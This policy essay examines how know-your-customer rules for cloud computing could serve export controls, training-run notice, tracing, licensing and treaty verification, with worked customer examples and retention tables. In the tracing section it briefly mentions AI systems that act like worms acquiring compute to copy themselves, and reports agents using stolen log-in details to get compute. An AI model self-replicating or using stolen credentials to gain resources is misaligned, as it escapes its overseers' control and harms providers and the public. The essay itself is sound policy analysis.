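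Expiry dates stop a power from lasting longer than the reason for it, but only if renewal involves a real decision. Presidents have renewed the 2015 cyber emergency behind the 2021 order every year with little debate. Section 702 has had expiry dates since 2008, and Congress has debated it at length each time. Yet the 2024 renewal bill, passed against a deadline, widened the definition of a service provider. A law on compute records could reduce this risk by letting Congress extend it quickly only if the text stayed the same, so that any new purpose would need a separate bill. It should also require providers and agencies to delete the records if the law lapses. Otherwise the duty to collect records would end, but the existing ones would remain available to officials.

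## Which design each purpose needs, and where purposes conflict

Safeguards on customer records only work if the people drafting a law know which records each purpose needs. The six purposes need very different ones:

| Purpose | Whom to identify | Compute threshold | Depth of knowledge | When | Who receives the records | How long to keep them | Provider's duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
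| Enforcing chip export controls | Companies with a restricted-country parent, including those renting through others | 12 million TPP (758 H100s) | Ownership up to the ultimate parent; type of job if an exception depends on it | Before the rental, and whenever it grows | Export control agency | Five years | Refuse without a licence |
| Early notice of training runs | Every large customer, domestic or foreign | A reservation big enough for 10^25 FLOP | Name, owner, number of chips, dates | When the customer signs | Agency that tests models | A year after the rental ends | Report |
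| Checking developers' reports | Developers near or above a legal threshold | 4.7 million H100-hours, for a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Chip-hours first, then utilisation and run logs if needed | After the run | AI regulator or an auditor | As long as the regulator can reopen a declaration | Report |
| Tracing a harmful model | Everyone | None | Verified name, payments, log-ins, server addresses | Before first use | Police with a court order | Two years from each log-in | Keep records until police ask |
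| Withholding compute | Developers that need a licence or are suspended, and their subsidiaries | The licence threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP | Identity and ownership | Before supply, and when an order arrives | AI regulator | Until the order and any appeal end | Refuse when ordered |
| Verifying a treaty | Every large customer, under a code | Well below the treaty limit, plus total hours for all chips | Chip-hours by site; names if inspectors challenge an entry | At least quarterly | Inspectors | Until inspectors close the accounts | Report |

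The export row largely follows the US rule now in force. The other rows are recommendations based on how each job can fail. Published comparisons of designs are less specific. The closest, by Heim and colleagues, sorts schemes by what the provider does and isn't meant to be ready to implement. It also distinguishes two arrangements relevant to the last column. A provider can hold records and release them only when the law demands it, for example under a warrant, or it can report to the government unprompted. Heim and colleagues think holding records is enough in many cases, but that regulators might require reports in others, such as for a large training run.

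### Three customers

Three customers who all rent H100s show how little the purposes overlap:

| | Chinese-owned subsidiary in Malaysia | US company in Virginia | Person fine-tuning an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | 30,000 | 8 |
| Length of rental | 90 days | 100 days | 7 days |
| H100-hours | 2.16 million | 72 million | 1,344 |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $4.3 million | $144 million | $2,700 |
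| Aggregate TPP | 15.8 million | 475 million | 127,000 |
| FLOP at 40% utilisation | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| Purposes that need a record | Export control | Early notice, checking reports, withholding, treaty | Tracing |

The subsidiary exceeds the export threshold by about a third but uses only 3 per cent of 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP threshold low enough to include it would also include any company in the world that spent about $4 million on H100s. Training compute would be a poor measure for export control anyway, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them, as its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains.

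How the subsidiary uses its chips may also matter, because the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. This exemption could be large. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that the operator of the two largest data centres in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. The company is probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk.

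The US company rents 40 times the export threshold, but an American company renting chips in America is not an export-control concern. It could become one if it rented the same chips in Norway to train models for a company from a restricted country, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes.

The US company also passes 10^26 FLOP by less than 3 per cent. At 39 per cent utilisation it would fall just short, so its provider couldn't tell from the bill whether the developer's legal duties applied.

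Records on customers who fine-tune models have to be collected before anyone needs them, because they become useful only if an altered model later turns up in an attack.

### Foreign customers or everyone

Export control targets foreign ownership, but a provider can't identify its foreign-owned customers without asking the American-owned ones the same questions. For large customers, this conflict is easy to avoid. The provider asks all of them who owns them, and separate legal rules determine which agency receives the information. The provider reports customers with a parent company in a restricted country to BIS, and reports very large compute reservations to the agency that tests models, whatever the customer's nationality.

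Heim and colleagues want the United States to cover domestic customers at frontier scale, because American companies can also produce dangerous models. They also point out that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals and generally restrict data about companies much less. Checking who owns a company that is spending $144 million is a small intrusion.

The legal basis is harder to share. The 2021 order on cloud customers relies on emergency powers against foreign threats, so extending the same duty to Americans would probably take an act of Congress or a different existing power, such as the Defense Production Act.

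For small accounts, the choice is still between having providers verify only foreigners, which a hacker can evade by claiming to be American, and having them verify everyone, which creates files on millions of people to find a few hackers.

### Tracing and privacy

Two papers that favour customer identification would not apply it to small customers. Egan and Heim rejected a threshold low enough to monitor all AI models because it would burden industry and collect too much information to be useful. They would leave the risks from smaller models to other safeguards, such as intelligence monitoring of people already under suspicion.

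Heim and colleagues list tracing after an incident as a benefit of record keeping, but their scheme covers only frontier customers, which limits that benefit. A register of those customers might help trace an attack by a large developer's own system, but it would have no entry for someone renting eight chips.

One argument for low thresholds concerns AI systems rather than human hackers. In a footnote, Egan and Heim mention an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and tries to obtain more computing to copy itself. They want providers to ensure that whoever rents chips is a legitimate legal entity. Such a system might need only a handful of chips to run a copy, too few to reach any frontier threshold. But the check would not stop a system that used stolen log-in details, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, instead of opening its own account.

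Tiers can reduce the harm to privacy. Small customers' records could stay with the provider, out of any government database, and police would need a court order to see each one. But the provider would still have to collect everyone's details before anyone knew who the attacker would be. If ten of a provider's million small accounts led to an investigation, the provider would have verified 999,990 customers whose records no investigation needed.

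So a government has to choose how much tracing it wants. One compromise is to require address and log-in history for every account, but a verified name only for large customers. The fine-tuner would then leave a record of a payment card and an internet address, which is often enough to find a careless person. It is seldom enough to find a careful attacker, but careful attackers can also defeat identity checks, so the compromise gives up less tracing than it first appears to. For AI risks, it is probably the better choice.

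### Refusing a customer or keeping it in view

A provider can't both turn away the Malaysian subsidiary and monitor what it rents. Egan and Heim would monitor most Chinese customers rather than turn them away, to learn how they use American compute before imposing wider restrictions. They would refuse above-threshold computing only to companies on the US trade blacklist that don't have a licence. Under the November rule, the default is to refuse every company whose parent is in a restricted country.

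A licence can combine the two approaches for a single customer. BIS could let the subsidiary rent 1,000 chips for 90 days on condition that the provider reports the subsidiary's chip-hours every month and cuts off its access if it hides another rental. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about 100 more applications a year under the rule, which is few enough to write conditions for each one. But ChinaTalk also reports that BIS has been taking much longer to process licences in recent years. Long delays could make a licence useless to a company that wants chips for only three months.

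If BIS licenses some rentals, it still has to decide how much compute to let through in total. ChinaTalk's model suggests that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and about a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. In the model, every 10 percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops puts China a little over a month further behind in frontier compute by the end of 2028. If BIS licensed 30 per cent of the rentals to watch them, it would therefore give up a little over three months of delay.

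ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and they measure China's compute, not the quality of its models. But they give a rough estimate of what the United States would give up to keep track of customers. In return, it would learn which Chinese companies were renting, how much they used and when a very large run might be under way, but not what they were building. Three months seems a lot to give up for that information, unless the chips would otherwise reach China through smugglers.

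Private companies may make this choice before BIS does. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease of 100,000 chips in early November after US officials expressed concerns, and that chip sellers have told cloud companies to drop Chinese customers. If BIS wants to keep monitoring some customers, it will have to tell cloud companies clearly that they won't lose their chip orders by serving a customer with a licence.

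### Secrecy and disclosure

Suppose the police suspect that the US company in Virginia is a front for a foreign developer with a stolen model. They don't want anyone to alert the company. Meanwhile, inspectors under a treaty that limits training to 10^26 FLOP want to know who used 72 million chip-hours.

Sending different records to different recipients resolves most of this conflict. The inspectors see each customer's chip-hours under a code instead of a name. The police investigation appears only in the provider's log of official requests, which the inspectors don't need. The conflict returns if the inspectors challenge the entry for the customer under investigation and demand the name. The government could ask for a delay, but it would have to be short, because 100,000 H100s can pass 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. A treaty might let each side delay an answer by a week, a few times a year, while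 the inspectors sampled the chips at the site. A government would then rarely have to choose between protecting an investigation and complying with the treaty.

Secrecy in investigations can also conflict with fairness to the customer. A developer that may lose its chips needs to know why, so that it can fix the problem or appeal. In banking, however, US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious-activity report. A single set of rules for all compute records would not suit both cases, but a law can treat routine and suspicious reports differently. Under such a law, a provider could send the customer a copy of a report made simply because the customer rented a lot of chips, but would have to keep a report of a suspected false identity secret. If the government wanted to use a secret report to suspend the customer, it would have to disclose its reasons.

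### How long to keep each record

Most of the conflict over retention disappears if a law sets periods for each type of record instead of one period for the whole customer file:

| Record | Purpose that needs it longest | Suggested period |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of passports and other identity documents | None, once the provider has checked them | Delete after the check, but keep a note of it |
| Log-ins and server addresses | Tracing | Two years from each log-in |
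| Ownership details | Export control | Five years |
| Utilisation and other machine data | Checking developers' reports | Until the regulator accepts the declaration |
| Monthly chip-hours for each large customer | Treaty verification | Ten years |

The records that are useful for longest are fortunately among the least intrusive, since monthly chip-hours say almost nothing about any individual.

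A provider needs to keep all customers' log-in records only until a victim notices an attack and investigators identify the provider, rather than for years. Existing US law then lets investigators order the provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days, and renew the order for another 90, while they apply for access.

Some altered models would still exist after the log-in records that might have identified whoever altered them had been deleted. A government could keep every small customer's log-in records for ten years to solve such cases, but only a tiny share of the records would relate to them, and a thief who broke in would get all of the records. Deletion is the better choice here, although some people who alter models will escape.

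### Denying a rival compute and asking for its records

Export control conflicts with a treaty, and dividing the records among agencies will not resolve that conflict. BIS says its restrictions "will undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on US chips. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the rule violated understandings between the two countries and that China would take "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A treaty would require China to give a list of its chips and largest AI customers to the US government, which is trying to limit both.

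Governments have managed to pursue denial and verification together before. The United States and its allies restricted computer exports to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom, which lasted until 1994. In the same period, American inspectors visited Soviet missile sites under a 1987 treaty banning a whole class of missiles. But those inspectors counted missiles, which America had never sold to the Soviet Union, while inspectors under a treaty on training would count the same chips that export controls are meant to keep out of China.

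This matters most for smuggled chips. A treaty works only if China declares every chip, since undeclared ones could train a forbidden model. But if the declaration included serial numbers, BIS could use them to find out who had sold the smuggled chips, then prosecute the seller and blacklist the buyer. That would give China a strong reason to leave those chips off the list. The United States could promise an amnesty for any chip declared by a certain date, but it would then be forgiving the smuggling its export controls exist to prevent.

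A government could make the choice gradually by trading access for records. The Federal Register's January 2026 rule on chip sales to China does this on a small scale through its customer checks. The United States is relying on companies in China to screen their own customers, and the obvious way to punish one that doesn't is to refuse its next shipment. On a larger scale, a government could license rentals in third countries in return for declarations about training inside China, but this would allow access to compute that the November rule was meant to deny.

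Third countries complicate any such deal. The subsidiary's chips are American-made, its parent is Chinese and the data centre is in Malaysia. A treaty between the United States and China would have to specify which government declares the chips and how inspectors could enter a country that hadn't signed.

Malaysia's willingness to help may also depend on how the United States treats it in the meantime. BIS has said it will consider import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion of its rule. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering, uses pressure too. Egan and Heim describe how it publishes lists of countries with weak safeguards and calls for countermeasures against them. But it also offers countries common standards to write into their own law. BIS, by contrast, wrote the chip rule with only two other parts of the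 US government.

### One shared scheme or several narrow ones

Egan and Heim make the best published case for a single scheme. Each provider would identify its large customers once, and the government could use that check to enforce export controls, notice unusual training runs and confirm that developers followed any safety rules that became mandatory. It could add a rule later without building a new system to enforce it. One agency would also build up expertise, as the US Treasury's financial-crime unit has for banks. That unit's 2024 budget request was $229 million, including funding for 350 staff.

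Sharing one scheme across purposes would save compute providers little money, although lower cost is the most obvious argument for it. Compliance can be expensive, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. But suppose 50 cloud customers each rent enough compute for 10^25 FLOP, and a thorough check costs $4,500. Checking each customer separately under three laws would cost $450,000 more than checking each one once, while those customers would together spend at least $700 million renting chips. A shared scheme would save nothing on small customers, because tracing is the only purpose that requires identifying them.

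The better argument for sharing is that it lets a government recognise the same customer in different places. If three sister companies each rented as much compute as the Malaysian subsidiary, the four together would pass 10^25 FLOP, although each had used less than a third of that. BIS might know that the four had the same parent, but an agency that received only early notices would see four separate medium-sized customers, or none of them.

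The first argument for narrow schemes is that different purposes require covering different services. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief, shows why definitions matter in the bill that would let BIS control remote access. The Senate version covers only infrastructure as a service, so it would miss a company that trained a model on a managed platform, where the provider also runs the training software. IAPS recommends adding such platforms. The House version appears to go further and include finished software that people use over the internet, which could give BIS authority over access to American AI models.

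A tracing law should cover hosted models, but an export law aimed at chips doesn't need to. If one law used the same definition for both purposes, Congress would either leave out some of the best tracing evidence or give BIS a power over AI models that Congress might not have intended. IAPS doesn't think Congress must exclude hosted models from the export bill, but it wants clear limits on what BIS could do with them. Those limits would be easier to write in separate laws.

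A shared scheme can also group unrelated customers together. Egan and Heim suggest that providers report customers who match a "high-risk" profile. Possible signs include being blacklisted, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding and a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. An ambitious start-up in California could show the last sign. A model-testing agency would want to know about that start-up, but an export investigator would have no reason to look into it.

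Narrow schemes are also harder to expand quietly. Heim and colleagues already propose using the same records to track the environmental impact of AI and to plan how governments distribute computing. Both uses may be good, and aggregated figures would be enough for either, but they show how people find new uses for a shared register. Separate laws may also last longer. The 2021 order on identifying customers stayed in force after the 2023 order on training reports was revoked.

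A designer can get most of the benefits of both by sharing the identity check and separating the powers. For each large customer, the provider would verify the name and owners once and use a code that was the same at every provider. Each law would then list which facts went to which agency:

- For the Malaysian subsidiary, BIS would receive the name, the parent company and the aggregate TPP. The model-testing agency would receive nothing unless the whole group had reserved enough for 10^25 FLOP.
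- For the US company, the model-testing agency would receive the reservation and the AI regulator would receive the chip-hours. BIS would receive nothing.
- The fine-tuner would have no code, only an ordinary account with the provider.

The institution that issued the codes could link all the records, so it would need to be independent of all the agencies and do little more than tell them whether two customers belonged to the same group. Even then, it would be an obvious target for hackers and for pressure from governments. A country that doesn't trust any institution with that job should accept the gaps between narrow schemes.

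Providers may separate some of their customers anyway. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider whether to separate computing for restricted-country customers from the rest, because the rule adds up capacity across linked data centres. Separation would make export checks easier, but it could also spread one developer's work across more contracts and buildings, making early notice and treaty checks harder without a shared code.

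### What to settle first

Before choosing a compute threshold, a designer should decide whether the rule is meant to trace small customers. A rule that does this will cover millions of people, require identity checks before anyone can open an account, and face the strongest privacy objections. The other five purposes only require identifying a much smaller group of large customers, nearly all of them companies.

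The next decision is whether to refuse service to restricted companies or to serve and monitor them. Companies that expect to be refused have a reason to hide who they are, which makes the records less reliable for every other use.

The definitions of "owner", "provider" and the services covered should also be settled before the threshold. A regulator can adjust the threshold as chips improve, within limits set by law, but it can't easily add a type of company that the law left out. Commenters can raise these points during the comment period on the November rule.

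For data centres abroad, the United States has chosen to refuse Chinese customers but allow for licences. It has not settled whether it wants to identify small customers. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify how the rules apply to data centres inside the United States. BIS would then have to choose again between refusing Chinese customers and monitoring them.
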